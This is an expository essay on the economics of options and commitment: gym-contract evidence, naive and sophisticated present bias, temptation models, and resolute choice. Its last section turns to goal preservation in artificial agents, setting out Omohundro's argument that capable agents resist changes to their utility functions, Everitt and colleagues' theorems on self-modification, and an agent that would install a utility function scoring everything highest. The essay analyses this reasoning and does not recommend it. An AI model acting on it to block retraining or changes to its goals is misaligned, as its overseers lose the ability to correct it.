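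An agent may pay to remove an option if its later self would use it in a way that its current self dislikes. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) extended Kreps's theory to agents that prefer flexibility in some contingencies and commitment in others. They also showed that the future preferences an agent is preparing for can be identified essentially uniquely from a rich enough record of how it ranks sets of options, which was not possible in Kreps's model.

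Ahn and Sarver compare the tastes an agent prepares for with the tastes its later choices reveal. If the two match, the agent has correctly anticipated its own behaviour. They also identify when an agent has completely overlooked some of its possible tastes. A single unused option therefore proves little about an agent's forecast. Better evidence would be an agent repeatedly paying for options as if it would use them more often than it does.

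### Options that affect choices without being used

An option can also be valuable because it deters a later self. Suppose a person has some savings on Monday and will be tempted on Tuesday to spend them on a party. She is also booking a holiday, and on Monday she can pay extra for the right to cancel it on Wednesday and get her money back. Her selves on the three days score the possible outcomes as follows.

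| What she does | Monday's self, u_1 | Tuesday's self, u_2 | Wednesday's self, u_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves and takes the holiday | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Saves and cancels the holiday | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Spends and takes the holiday | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Spends and cancels the holiday | 0 | 1 | 3 |

If she can't cancel the holiday, Tuesday's self spends the savings, because spending gives it 6 and saving gives it only 4. Monday's self then gets 2. If she can cancel, Wednesday's self would cancel if the savings were gone, because that would give it 3 instead of 2. Tuesday's self foresees this and saves, because saving gives it 4 and spending would now give it only 1. Wednesday's self then keeps the holiday, and Monday's self gets 10.

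If she is sophisticated on Monday, she will therefore pay up to 8 for the right to cancel, although she is certain she will never use it. She wouldn't want to use it, because spending the savings and then losing the holiday is the worst outcome under u_1. The earlier result doesn't apply here because the right to cancel changes what her Tuesday self does.

The deterrent works only if Wednesday's self would prefer to cancel. If u_3 gave that outcome 1 instead of 3, Tuesday's self would ignore the threat. Tuesday's self must also forecast Wednesday's choice correctly. If Monday's self is naive, she won't pay for the right to cancel, because she expects Tuesday's self to save anyway. She then mistakenly refuses an option that would have been worth 8 even though it would never be used.

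An agent may also value having choices for their own sake. A woman might want to be free to leave her home town even though she is sure she will stay. In Hibbard's framework, her observations can include which options are open to her. Her history then differs depending on whether she is free to leave, and her utility function can rank the history with that freedom higher even though she does the same things in both. She can therefore pay for the freedom without making a mistake.

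Valuing freedom for its own sake is hard to tell apart from being uncertain about future tastes. In *Inter-Temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, Kraus and Sagi (1999) derived a "utility for flexibility" from a theory of changing tastes, in which the set that bounds an agent's potential tastes may shrink over time but never grows. Someone who wants flexibility only because her tastes are unsettled might therefore be willing to pay less for it as they settle, while someone who values freedom itself might not.

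### The evidence from gym memberships

The best-known evidence that people pay for options they don't use comes from health clubs. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, examined three years of records for 7,752 members of three clubs in New England. Staff swiped members' cards at each visit, so the data include actual attendance as well as payments. At two of the clubs, the standard choices were:

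- a monthly contract for $70 to $85 a month, which renewed automatically until the member cancelled;
- an annual contract for the price of ten months, which expired unless the member renewed it;
- a pass for ten visits, which cost $100.

If a gym charges $10 a visit, an $80 monthly fee saves money only for someone who goes more than eight times a month. The 866 people who began with an unsubsidised monthly contract went an average of 4.36 times a month in their first six months, which works out at $17.27 a visit. Eighty percent of them would have paid less for the same visits with ten-visit passes. Among the earliest people to join, those on monthly contracts lost an average of $614 of the $1,423 they spent over their whole membership. These members did use the gym, but they left unused their right to further visits at no extra charge.

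Uncertainty could explain why any one member paid too much, since she might have fallen ill or become busy at work, but it can't easily explain the average. If members had forecast their attendance correctly on the whole, some would have gone less than they expected and others more, and as a group they would have paid no more than $10 a visit. DellaVigna and Malmendier also surveyed 48 people at a California shopping mall, who expected on average to visit their health clubs 9.5 times in the next month. Members in the main study averaged 4.17 visits. This comparison is weaker evidence than the attendance records because it involves two different groups.

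The monthly contract also gave members the option to leave at the end of any month. Members paid for this option by giving up the annual discount, but many were slow to use it. On average, monthly members paid $187 for the 2.31 full months between their last visit and the end of their contract. After 14 months, people who had started on the monthly contract were 17% more likely to be enrolled than those who had started on the annual one. This is surprising because frequent visitors tended to choose the annual contract.

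DellaVigna and Malmendier considered nine explanations for these patterns. Risk aversion should matter little for such small sums. The trouble of buying a pass would explain the results only if people valued the few minutes needed to fill out a form at more than $70. Pride in being a member doesn't explain why annual members, who had made the larger commitment, were less likely to stay. Forgetfulness could explain late cancellations, but people who knew they were forgetful should have avoided contracts that renewed automatically.

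Sophisticated present-biased people have a better reason to choose a flat fee. Suppose a visit takes an effort of 3, costs another 2 at the door and brings a benefit of 8 the next day. With β = 0.5, going is worth −5 + 4 = −1 to a person deciding that day, so she stays home. If she has already paid a flat fee, going is worth −3 + 4 = +1, so she goes. Because the fee changes her choice, she may be right to pay it even if it costs more per visit.

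However, sophisticated members should cancel promptly once they stop going. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated that if cancelling saved $1 a day, they would delay by about 5 days with a β of 0.8 and less than 15 days with a β of 0.5. Naive members with a β of 0.7 would delay by more than 60 days, which is close to the delay found in the records. These figures depend on assumptions about how much effort cancelling takes.

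Naivety about present bias can therefore explain the main findings, but other explanations remain. People might overestimate how efficiently they will get things done, including cancelling a contract, and so make the same mistakes without any change in their utility functions. Pressure from sales staff could also explain most of the results, though not the optimistic forecasts in the survey. Some members were informed about their options. Members of one health insurance plan could choose between a discounted flat-rate contract and paying $6 a visit, but those who took the monthly contract paid an average of $10.31 a visit.

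### Later tests of people's forecasts

In a later experiment, *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, Acland and Levy (2013) offered people incentives to go to the gym and asked them to predict how often they would go afterwards. People greatly overpredicted their attendance, which Acland and Levy interpreted as partial naivety. The incentives also produced a lasting increase in attendance, which the subjects appear not to have foreseen. People may therefore misjudge their future preferences both by expecting too much self-control and by failing to predict that exercise will become a habit.

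In *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control*, Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky found that gym members remember going more often than they did. Those with the largest errors about the past also overestimated their future attendance the most, and they were willing to pay less for something that would motivate them to go. The researchers estimated that people with more biased memories were more naive about their present bias but not more present-biased. This helps to explain how people can stay naive even after many missed visits, though a correlation between the two errors doesn't show that one causes the other.

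Research on subscriptions shows that people pay for services they no longer want, but it is less clear that wrong forecasts are the reason. When a bank replaces someone's payment card, the person has to actively renew subscriptions that would otherwise continue automatically. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) found much higher cancellation rates in the months when this happened, in all ten services they studied. They estimated that obstacles to cancelling roughly double sellers' revenue on average, assuming the same people subscribe initially.

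In their models, this happens because of either inattention or the cost of switching. In *Discussion*, a set of slides about the study, Strulov-Shlain argues that many subscribers would not sign up again if their subscriptions suddenly ended, and that the right remedy depends on why they don't cancel. Neither inattention nor switching costs require a change in the utility function. A person who foresaw either could still subscribe if the early months were valuable enough. To show that she made a mistake when she signed up, one would also need to know how long she expected to stay.

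### Contracts for naive buyers

A company that forecasts its customers' choices better than they do can profit from the difference. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, analysed a monopolist whose customers have one utility function, u, when they sign a contract and another, v, when they act on it. The company knows about the change. Each customer believes she will still have u with probability θ, which is 0 for a sophisticated customer and 1 for a naive one.

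In one example, a visitor to a casino wants to play a slot machine once and will pay up to $6. After playing, she will pay up to $5 for each of ten more games. The casino lets her either pay $6 a game or get the first game free, with the right to play ten more for $49.99.

If she is naive, she takes the second deal because she expects to play the free game and leave. But after that game she values the other ten at $50, so she buys them. By her original utility function, she has paid $49.99 for something worth $6. If she is sophisticated, she chooses to pay $6 a game because she knows this price will stop her from playing again.

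Eliaz and Spiegler call the eleven games the "real" action and the single free game the "imaginary" action, because the naive customer expects to choose it but never does. The casino charges nothing directly for this unused option to play once and leave, but uses it to get the customer to accept the deal.

In general, if a_u is the action a customer would choose with u, a_v is the action she would choose with v, and t(a) is the price of action a, she values the contract at

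θ · [u(a_u) − t(a_u)] + (1 − θ) · [u(a_v) − t(a_v)].

She judges both actions by u and is uncertain only about which one she will choose. The second casino deal's expected value under u is 6θ − 43.99(1 − θ), which is positive only if θ is above about 0.88. A visitor who thinks there is a 20% chance of getting hooked should therefore refuse.

When customers have many degrees of naivety, the monopolist does best by offering a menu of contracts. Relatively sophisticated customers all choose the same contract, which commits them to the action that is best according to their original utility function after allowing for the company's costs. More naive customers choose contracts that exploit them, and the company's profit rises with their naivety. The review *Behavioral Contract Theory* uses the term "exploitative contracting" for contracts designed mainly to take advantage of customers' mistakes.

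Partly understanding their own present bias may protect customers less when they are certain of a wrong forecast of their behavior. According to *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, even borrowers who misjudge their present bias only slightly choose loans on which they later delay part of the repayment and pay a penalty. Because they expect to repay on time, they also underestimate the cost of credit and borrow too much.

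The exercise example shows that a small error in predicting one's own bias can be enough to make a person pay for an option she won't use. Suppose her β is 0.5 but she is sure that it will be 0.55, and a gym offers a class that takes an effort of 4.2 and brings a benefit of 8 the next day. She expects to value that benefit at 0.55 × 8 = 4.4 on the day of the class, so she plans to go and will pay up to 0.5 × (8 − 4.2) = 1.9 for a place. On the day, she values it at only 0.5 × 8 = 4 and stays at home. However small the gap between her real and expected β, a seller can choose an effort that falls between the two resulting values of the benefit. In the credit model, banning sudden jumps in penalties can make borrowers better off.

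Gym contracts also fit this theory. DellaVigna and Malmendier showed earlier that when customers are overconfident about their self-control, a gym's most profitable contract has a visit price below cost, renews automatically, and takes some effort to cancel. Typical contracts in the Boston area have these features. But Eliaz and Spiegler point out that, in the same model, companies also have reason to charge sophisticated customers less than cost for each visit, because the low price helps them commit to going. So you can't tell from the visit price whether a gym is helping its customers follow their plans or profiting when they don't.

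## Paying to remove one's own later options

While a naive agent pays for options that it won't use, a sophisticated agent may pay to remove options that it would otherwise use. Economists call this commitment, which means acting now to remove later options, or to make them harder or more expensive to choose, so that a later self does what the present one wants.

### What a lock is worth

Suppose the agent can buy a lock before the first move of the A/B game that makes A the only letter it can send at step 2. Without the lock, the sophisticated agent sends BB, which is worth 1 under u_1. With the lock, it can safely send A first, and AA is worth 10. It will therefore pay up to 9 for the lock, or for a device that stops the program from overwriting its utility function. The naive agent will pay nothing for either, because it expects to send AA anyway.

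The lock also changes what other purchases are worth. The tool that raises the score of AA from 10 to 12 is worthless to the sophisticated agent without the lock, but worth 2 with it. If the program overwrites the function only with probability p, the lock is worth 11p when p is below 9/11 and 9 when p is higher. At p = 0.5, the lock is worth 5.5.

In the exercise example, a sophisticated person will pay up to 1 today, the plan's full present value, for a promise that binds her to go tomorrow. A naive person pays nothing because she thinks she doesn't need the promise.

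Such a device has to withstand the later self's attempts to undo it. Once the agent has sent A, its later self scores AB at 10 and AA at −1, so it would accept a loss of up to 11 to break the lock. Odysseus foresaw this problem when he wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He had his companions tie him to the mast and told them to resist his attempts to get free. Strotz used Homer's lines about tightening the ropes as the epigraph to his 1956 paper.

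Strotz also allowed for a milder device, a penalty that the later self will suffer if it misbehaves. Exercising will be worth −2 to the woman tomorrow, so a penalty of more than 2 on the same day will get her to exercise. If the penalty falls a day later, she will count only half of it, so it must exceed 4. A large enough penalty does her no harm, because she exercises and so never incurs it.

A partially naive person can choose too small a penalty. Suppose she believes that her β will be 0.7 when it is really 0.5. She expects exercising to be worth −6 + 0.7 × 8 = −0.4 to her tomorrow, so she thinks a penalty of 0.5 for staying at home will be enough to make her exercise. But exercising turns out to be worth −6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2, so she stays at home and incurs the penalty. She would have been better off fully naive, because she wouldn't have set a penalty, or fully sophisticated, because she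 would have set one large enough to make her exercise.

Sometimes an agent can keep to a plan by delaying a later option instead of removing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a retirement scheme that starts deducting money from a worker's pay in a month, charges a significant penalty for withdrawals, and requires a month's notice from anyone who wants to leave. The notice period matters because it means quitting brings no immediate pleasure. The worker would have to wait a month for the extra pay, and when the money is that far off, she prefers to save it.

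An agent can also limit its later choices by modifying itself. In an example of Derek Parfit's that the encyclopedia retells, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all even if he complies, so he takes a drug that makes him irrational for a short time. Threats no longer affect him, and the robber's best course is to leave before the police arrive. The man chooses to take the drug by the standard he has beforehand, though for a while afterwards he won't be able to follow that standard.

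### How the present self values a menu

To study commitment in general, economists use Kreps's opportunity sets, which they usually call menus. If u is a sophisticated agent's current utility function and v is the function that its later self will have, the agent values a menu M at

V(M) = max u(x), over those x in M with v(x) ≥ v(y) for every y in M.

The lecture slides *Temptation and Self Control* (2024) call this the Strotz representation. The later self picks the option that v ranks highest, and the present self evaluates that choice using u. The formula breaks ties in the present self's favour. After the agent has sent A in the A/B game, the menu {A} is worth 10 under u_1, and the menu {A, B} is worth −1 because the later self will pick B.

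The item that the later self picks from two combined menus must come from one of them, so the combined menu is worth exactly as much as that one. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) call this condition No Compromise in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*. They proved that, with finitely many options, any complete and transitive ranking of menus that satisfies No Compromise could come from an agent of this kind.

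Their approach lets an economist use an agent's choice of menus to infer what she expects to pick later, without asking her or waiting to see what she does. If she would rather have x alone than a choice between x and y, and considers that choice no better than y alone, she must expect to pick y.

To find out whether the forecast is right, the economist also has to watch the later choices. Gul and Pesendorfer's test is to delete the items that the agent doesn't pick and see whether this changes how she values the menu. It doesn't for a sophisticated agent, but it may for a naive one, because she may have wrongly expected to pick one of the deleted items. A naive dieter, for example, values a menu of salad and cake for its salad, then eats the cake. If the salad is deleted, she values the menu less beforehand, although she will eat the cake either way.

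### Temptation without a change of taste

The test also fails for people who forecast correctly but dislike being tempted. In the morning, a woman wants a vegetarian lunch. She knows that at lunchtime she will crave a hamburger but order the vegetarian dish anyway. She may still prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers, because it spares her the effort of resisting.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, use this example to introduce a model with a different value for a menu:

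V(M) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over the whole menu. Here u is the person's ranking when she can commit herself to one item, and v measures how tempting an item is. At lunchtime she picks the item with the highest sum u + v. If she passes over the most tempting item, she bears a cost of self-control equal to the difference in v between that item and the one she eats.

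Suppose a salad has u = 4 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 0 and v = 3. The sum u + v is 4 for the salad and 3 for the burger, so she eats the salad. The menu with both is worth 4 − 3 = 1, while a menu with only the salad is worth 4. She will pay up to 3 to have the burger removed even though she is certain she wouldn't eat it. A sophisticated agent whose tastes will change would instead choose by v alone.

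| Menu | Value to the agent with changing tastes | Value to the tempted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 4 | 4 |
| Salad and burger | 0 (eats the burger) | 1 (eats the salad) |
| Burger only | 0 | 0 |

The agent with changing tastes pays more for the removal than the tempted agent does, 4 instead of 3, because it gains a different lunch and she gains only relief. The earlier result that an option is worth nothing if it has no effect on later choices assumed that utility depends only on what happens. It doesn't apply to the tempted agent, whose utility also depends on what she could have chosen.

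The two models differ in the middle row. Someone who ranks the mixed menu strictly between the other two violates No Compromise, so changing tastes can't explain her behaviour. Temptation, however, can explain any ranking that changing tastes can. For example, if the burger's v rises from 3 to 6, the tempted agent eats it, and the mixed menu is worth 6 − 6 = 0 to her. Her values are then 4, 0 and 0, the same as those of the agent with changing tastes.

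This is an instance of a general theorem in Gul and Pesendorfer's 2005 paper. For any finite set of choices by a sophisticated agent whose tastes change, a tempted agent with strong enough temptations would make the same choices. No finite record of behaviour can therefore establish that an agent's tastes have changed, though some records can rule it out.

Gul and Pesendorfer use this result to defend a different view of what commitment is for. A saver might choose an asset that she can't sell until next year over one that she could sell and spend at once. If her tastes change, she has helped her present self at the expense of a later self who would have liked the money, and there is no neutral way to say whether she is better off. On Gul and Pesendorfer's reading, her ranking stays the same throughout. She most prefers holding the locked asset and being unable to spend, then holding the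 other asset and spending, and last holding the other asset and not spending, because the strain of resisting would outweigh the benefit of saving. All her selves then agree that the locked asset was the better choice. On this view, a restriction benefits her if and only if she would vote for it when it was introduced.

The same idea explains preference reversals like those in the juice and film experiments. Suppose a person can have a reward worth 10 now or one worth 15 later, and the immediate reward has a temptation value of 7. If she waits, resisting temptation reduces the 15 to 8, so she takes the 10. If both rewards lie in the future, neither tempts her while she decides, so she chooses the 15. *Self-Control and the Theory of Consumption* (Gul and Pesendorfer 2002) builds a model of saving on this idea. Its consumer is tempted in every period to spend everything she has, so any wealth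 she can access makes saving harder, including wealth she would never have spent.

An agent's choices alone can't show which of these readings is correct, but other evidence can. The A/B agent stores its function in memory, and inspecting the memory before and after step 1 would show that u_2 has replaced u_1. A description of that agent as having one constant ranking and an overwhelming temptation would fit its choices but be wrong about how it works. We have no such record for people, which I suspect is why both readings survive.

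Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge in their 2001 paper that their model has limits. It assumes that only the most tempting item on a menu matters. From this they derive Set Betweenness, the condition that a combination of two menus is never better than the better one or worse than the worse one. But temptations might add up, so that someone who can easily refuse one dessert finds it exhausting to refuse ten. She could then prefer either menu alone to the two combined.

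A person may also give in to a temptation but still value the alternative. In their survey of these models, *Temptation*, Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011) consider a person who always picks b from the menu {a, b} but prefers that menu to b alone. They interpret this as self-deception, since she seems to believe she might choose a. Many of the gym members who paid for visits they never made would fit this description.

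### Keeping some options open

Commitment is risky when the agent doesn't know what it will need. Suppose a woman with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 has savings that will bring her 10 if she leaves them alone. She could instead spend them next month, which would bring her 6 in an ordinary month and 14 in an emergency. The probability of an emergency is q.

Today both dates are in the future, so she weighs them equally. She wants to save in an ordinary month and spend in an emergency. Next month she will value the savings at only 5, so she will spend them in both cases. Without a lock she can expect 6(1 − q) + 14q = 6 + 8q, and with one she gets 10. The lock is therefore worth 4 − 8q. If q is 0.1, she will pay up to 3.2 for it, but if q is above 0.5, she is better off without it.

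A fee for withdrawals can do better than a lock. If spending the savings costs her 1.5, she will leave them alone in an ordinary month, because 4.5 is less than 5. In an emergency she will pay the fee and keep 12.5. Her expected utility is 10 + 2.5q, which is more than the lock gives her whatever q is. The fee works because her later self needs the money much more in an emergency, so it deters her only in ordinary months.

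Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study the general problem. A person with a fixed budget expects both to learn something about her needs and to be tempted. She has to decide in advance which ways of dividing the budget her later self may choose from. They found that the best set of options always imposes a minimum level of savings, and they gave conditions under which that minimum is the only restriction she needs.

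A numerical example shows why some minimum helps. Suppose she divides 10 units between next month and the month after, and consuming c in a month gives her utility ln c. In an urgent month, next month's consumption counts three times as much. Looking ahead, she would like to save 5 in an ordinary month and 2.5 in an urgent one. With β = 0.5, she will actually save about 3.3 and 1.4.

A rule that she must save at least 2.5 has no downside by her present standard, since she never wants to save less than that, and it prevents her from overspending in an urgent month. The best minimum depends on how often urgent months occur. It is 2.5 if they make up half of all months and about 4.5 if they make up a tenth. With the higher minimum, she saves too much in urgent months, but the extra saving in ordinary months more than makes up for it.

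Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* corrected two of the original paper's results. It showed that the best arrangement can involve "money-burning", in which the person gives up resources that nobody receives. This can happen when there are only two possible levels of need, and the loss can fall on the person when her need is greatest. The withdrawal fee in the savings example is such a loss, since she pays it only in an emergency.

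Governments face the same choice when they adopt fiscal rules. Halac and Yared study a government that is biased towards present spending and privately observes shocks to the economy. A strict rule limits its deficits, but no rule can specify the right policy for every contingency. In their model the shocks persist, so this year's shock also helps predict the government's needs in later years.

### How much commitment people buy

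Lipman and Pesendorfer describe an experiment by Marco Casari that measured preference reversals and the demand for commitment. Subjects chose between $100 and a later payment of $110, with various delays before the payments. About 65% took the $100 when it was near and the $110 when both payments were further off. Casari then let these people choose between committing to the later payment now and deciding when the time came. When committing was free, 61.5% did so, but only 17.9% did when it reduced the payment by $2.

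The drop is large, but each figure is hard to interpret. When the commitment is free, people who are indifferent to it might tick either box, and if everyone chose at random, half would commit. The $2 price is a better test, but a refusal doesn't show naivety. Someone who finds $110 only slightly better than an earlier $100 would gain too little from the commitment to pay $2 for it, even if she predicted her own behaviour perfectly. Lipman and Pesendorfer also mention an objection to the first step. People may have reasons to treat particular dates differently, so apparent reversals may not be real ones.

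Field experiments involve larger decisions. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered bank customers a savings account that they could not draw on until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account and differed only in this restriction. According to Lipman and Pesendorfer, 28.8% of those offered the account took it, and savings rose significantly compared with a control group. Women who showed preference reversals were more likely to take the account, but the relationship was not statistically significant among men, which is a difficulty for the view that people commit themselves because they foresee a change in their preferences.

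Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi reported much higher take-up for Save More Tomorrow, a programme in which employees agree to put part of their future pay rises into their retirement savings. Of the employees offered it, 78% joined, and 80% of those stayed through at least four rises. Their savings rate went up. But employees could leave, so the programme restricted them much less than a locked account. Some may have stayed only because they put off leaving, as gym members put off cancelling.

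The theory gives several reasons why sales of commitment might be low even if most people's selves disagree. The most obvious is naivety. In the savings example with q = 0.1, the sophisticated woman will pay up to 3.2 for a lock. A naive woman expects to save in ordinary months and spend in emergencies, for an expected utility of 10.4. She therefore sees the lock as a loss of 0.4 and would want to be paid to accept it. A partially naive woman reaches the same conclusion if she expects her β to be above 0.6 when its true value is 0.5.

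Sophisticated people may have little demand for locks too. The value of the lock falls from 3.2 to 0.8 as the chance of an emergency rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and any inconvenience or fee reduces it further. Many people also have commitments already, and someone whose retirement savings are out of reach gains less from another locked account. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) lists mandatory pensions, social security, payroll savings plans and whole life insurance among the arrangements that reduce a saver's flexibility.

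### A planner and many doers

Shefrin and Thaler also question whether a change of preferences is enough to justify commitment. They imagine a man who shops for dinner at three in the afternoon, when he prefers fish, knowing that he will prefer meat at dinnertime. A sophisticated agent buys the fish, because it evaluates the dinner with its current utility function. Shefrin and Thaler think buying the fish is rational only if the man also regards his afternoon preference as the right one, and they don't say that he does.

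They contrast him with a man who always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and the food smells good. If he phoned in his order at three, he would order the right amount. He has a reason to trust his earlier self because he recognises his later self's error. They argue that Strotz relied on such a judgment without building it into his model. He trusted people to decide how much to save from a couple of years ahead, but not from today.

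Shefrin notes that when people discount hyperbolically, there are plans that all of a person's selves prefer to the consistent plan. In such cases nobody has to decide which self is right. To extend the exercise example, suppose she can exercise on each of four days, each time with an effort of 6 that day and a benefit of 8 the next. Left to themselves, none of her selves exercises, and each gets 0. If something makes her exercise on all four days, her day-1 self gets −6 + 0.5 × (2 + 2 + 2 + 8) = 1, and the later selves get 8, 7 and 6. Each self loses by exercising but gains more from the other selves' exercise. Even so, her day-1 self would rather bind only the later selves and start tomorrow, which it values at 3.

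Shefrin and Thaler's model divides a person into a "doer" for each period, who cares only about consumption in that period, and a single "planner", who has consistent preferences over how satisfied all the doers are. The doers share a lifetime budget, so whatever one consumes the others can't have, and each would consume as much as it could get. Strotz's model has a series of selves and no planner, though each self cares somewhat about the others.

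Commitment means something different in the two models. In Strotz's model, one self restrains another that has an equal claim to speak for the person. In the planner-doer model, the person has two sets of preferences at the same time, and the planner controls the doer in the ways a firm's owner controls employees whose interests differ from the firm's. The planner's preferences don't change as the time of the choice approaches, so they provide a lasting standard by which a restriction can count as an improvement.

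In his 2025 chapter, Shefrin argues that three decades of evidence favour this account over a game between selves. He connects planners and doers with Daniel Kahneman's distinction between slow, deliberate thinking and fast, automatic thinking. He argues that the game model assumes people deliberate quickly and without effort. Shefrin helped to invent the model he favours. His claim is about how people choose, so it doesn't count against using a game between selves to model an agent that calculates its later choices, as the sophisticated agent in the A/B game does.

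### Keeping a plan without a lock

Locks, fees and penalties cost something, but some philosophers think a rational agent often doesn't need them, because it can make a plan and keep it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Edward McClennen, David Gauthier and Michael Bratman hold that adopting a plan can change what it is rational to do later, even if it changes none of the payoffs. McClennen's view is known as resolute choice. A resolute agent in the A/B game would plan AA, send A, and then send A again although u_2 favours B, so it would score 10 by u_1 without paying for a lock.

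McClennen and Gauthier argue that it is rational to deliberate in whatever way best serves one's concerns, even if that sometimes means not choosing the best action. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is the clearest example. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You will have the money before you are due to drink, so you will have no reason to do it. If you foresee this, you can't intend to drink, and you don't get the money. A resolute person can form the intention because she will carry it out.

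Many philosophers find it absurd to drink the toxin once she has the money. If they are right, the puzzle counts against resolute choice. But her later self at least gains too, since by its own standard a million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither. The four days of exercise have the same structure. On day 4 she could get 8 instead of 6 by skipping her turn, but both are better than the 0 she would have without the plan.

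The case for resoluteness is much weaker in the A/B game. Under u_2, sending AA is worth −1, while the later self would have got 1 from BB without a plan. To keep the plan, that self must act against its own preferences to serve a utility function it no longer has, and it gets nothing in return. McClennen and Gauthier appeal to what serves the agent's concerns, but at step 2 those concerns are those of u_2.

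Bratman's version doesn't help here either. He thinks a planner should normally avoid changes of plan that it will later regret, so someone saving for retirement should resist one more indulgence. But an agent with u_2 at the end of the game would regret having kept the plan. Unless the first self has another reason to expect the later self to send A, it still has to choose between paying for the lock and sending B.

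## Why an agent may protect its current utility function

A lock controls one later choice. If the agent in the A/B game could make its later self keep u_1, it wouldn't need a lock, because that self would send the second A willingly. Several theorists of artificial agents have argued that almost any capable agent will try to keep its utility function unchanged, a tendency called goal preservation.

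### The argument

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built this idea into the design of a program that can rewrite any part of its own code (*Gödel Machines*, 2003). One part of the program interacts with the environment while another searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the program itself and its utility function. The program switches to new code when it has proved that switching now has a higher expected utility than keeping the old code. Keeping the old code includes continuing to search for something better, so the proof also shows that waiting would not be better.

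The machine can also replace its utility function, but only after proving that the new function is better according to the old one. For example, to replace u_1 with u_2 after sending A, it would have to prove that AB has higher utility than AA under u_1, which is false. The machine doesn't protect its other parts in this way. Schmidhuber notes that if repeating one simple action forever brought the most reward, the machine might delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

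*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all sufficiently capable systems will protect their utility functions, even without being specially designed to. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his talk on the paper, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent then works against everything it used to want. Because such a change affects all of an agent's later behaviour, Omohundro expects agents to think very carefully before they modify themselves.

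The argument has four premises:

- The agent chooses by its current utility function, u_t.
- Its later selves will choose by whatever functions they have then.
- Other things being equal, later selves that have u_t will do at least as well by u_t as later selves that don't, and sometimes better.
- The agent can foresee all this.

The agent therefore never gains, as judged by its current utility function u_t, from a change that affects only its later selves' goals. If the change would lead them to make choices that are worse according to u_t, the agent will give something up to prevent it.

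A naive agent doesn't meet the last premise, because it expects its later selves to share its goals whatever happens. An experienced-sum agent doesn't meet the first, because it scores later steps by the utility functions it will have then. Omohundro's own exceptions are cases in which other things are not equal. An agent with the odd goal of storing a utility function that always equals zero should overwrite the one it has. An agent with a very large function might save memory by deleting parts it never expects to need. An agent might also gain from other agents' reactions to its new goals, an exception Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman and considers the most interesting.

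### A frozen utility function as commitment

An agent that could freeze its utility function would have the most complete form of commitment. A commitment device such as a lock removes options, so the agent has to know in advance which options its later selves will misuse. With a frozen utility function, the agent can keep every option open, because its later selves will choose among them as its present self would want.

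In the savings example with a 10% chance of an emergency, a lock gives the woman an expected utility of 10 and a withdrawal fee gives her 10.25. If next month's self kept today's utility function, it would save in an ordinary month and spend in an emergency without paying a fee, for an expected utility of 10.4. The naive woman also expects 10.4, and freezing the function would make her forecast correct.

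A frozen function also solves Odysseus's problem, because a later self that still has the same function has no reason to undo anything.

However, an agent may have to change the program that computes its utility function to keep that function the same. The woman's discounting formula always measures delay from the present, so to preserve today's ranking she would have to attach today's weights to fixed dates. An artificial agent with such a formula would have a reason to rewrite it.

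### Choosing the next policy

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned Omohundro's argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, each action has two parts, a = (w, π′). The agent does w in the world and installs π′ as the policy that will choose its next action. In a second version, the agent installs a new utility function instead, and its next policy is the best one for that function.

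In the model, the agent can make any modification at any step and knows what each one does, which is more power than any real machine would have. Utility depends only on what happens in the world, so the agent neither gains nor loses utility from the modification itself.

Everitt and colleagues define an "ignorant" value, which corresponds to the naive agent's forecast, and a "realistic" value, which corresponds to the sophisticated agent's. Let V(h; π) be the value of a history h when policy π chooses next. If the agent now has policy π and is considering the action a = (w, π′), the two values are

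Q_ignorant(ha) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) · [u_t(hao) + γ · V_ignorant(hao; π)]

Q_realistic(ha) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) · [u_t(hao) + γ · V_realistic(hao; π′)].

Both formulas use the current utility function u_t to score the whole future. They differ only in the last symbol, which is the policy used to choose later actions. The ignorant formula uses the old policy π, even though the action has just replaced it with π′, while the realistic formula uses π′.

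Suppose that in the A/B game, the agent chooses its own utility function for step 2. It has four options at step 1, and the two agents use u_1 to value them as follows.

| First letter and next function | Naive agent's estimate | Sophisticated agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A, keep u_1 | 10 | 10 |
| A, install u_2 | 10 | −1 |
| B, keep u_1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, install u_2 | 1 | 1 |

The naive agent is indifferent between the first two rows because it expects to send AA either way. Everitt and colleagues prove this in general in Theorem 15. If two policies differ only in the modification they make at some step, they have the same ignorant value, so an agent that maximises this value may or may not modify itself. If someone offered the naive agent 0.01 to install u_2, it would accept and then lose 11 by sending AB instead of AA.

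An agent can modify itself in this sense without editing its code. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. The damage changes how the rover will choose from then on, but an ignorant value function doesn't account for that change. An agent could have an accurate model of its own hardware, including how it can be damaged, and still rank its actions by this function.

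An agent that scored each future step by the utility function it had at that step would install a function that gives everything the highest score.

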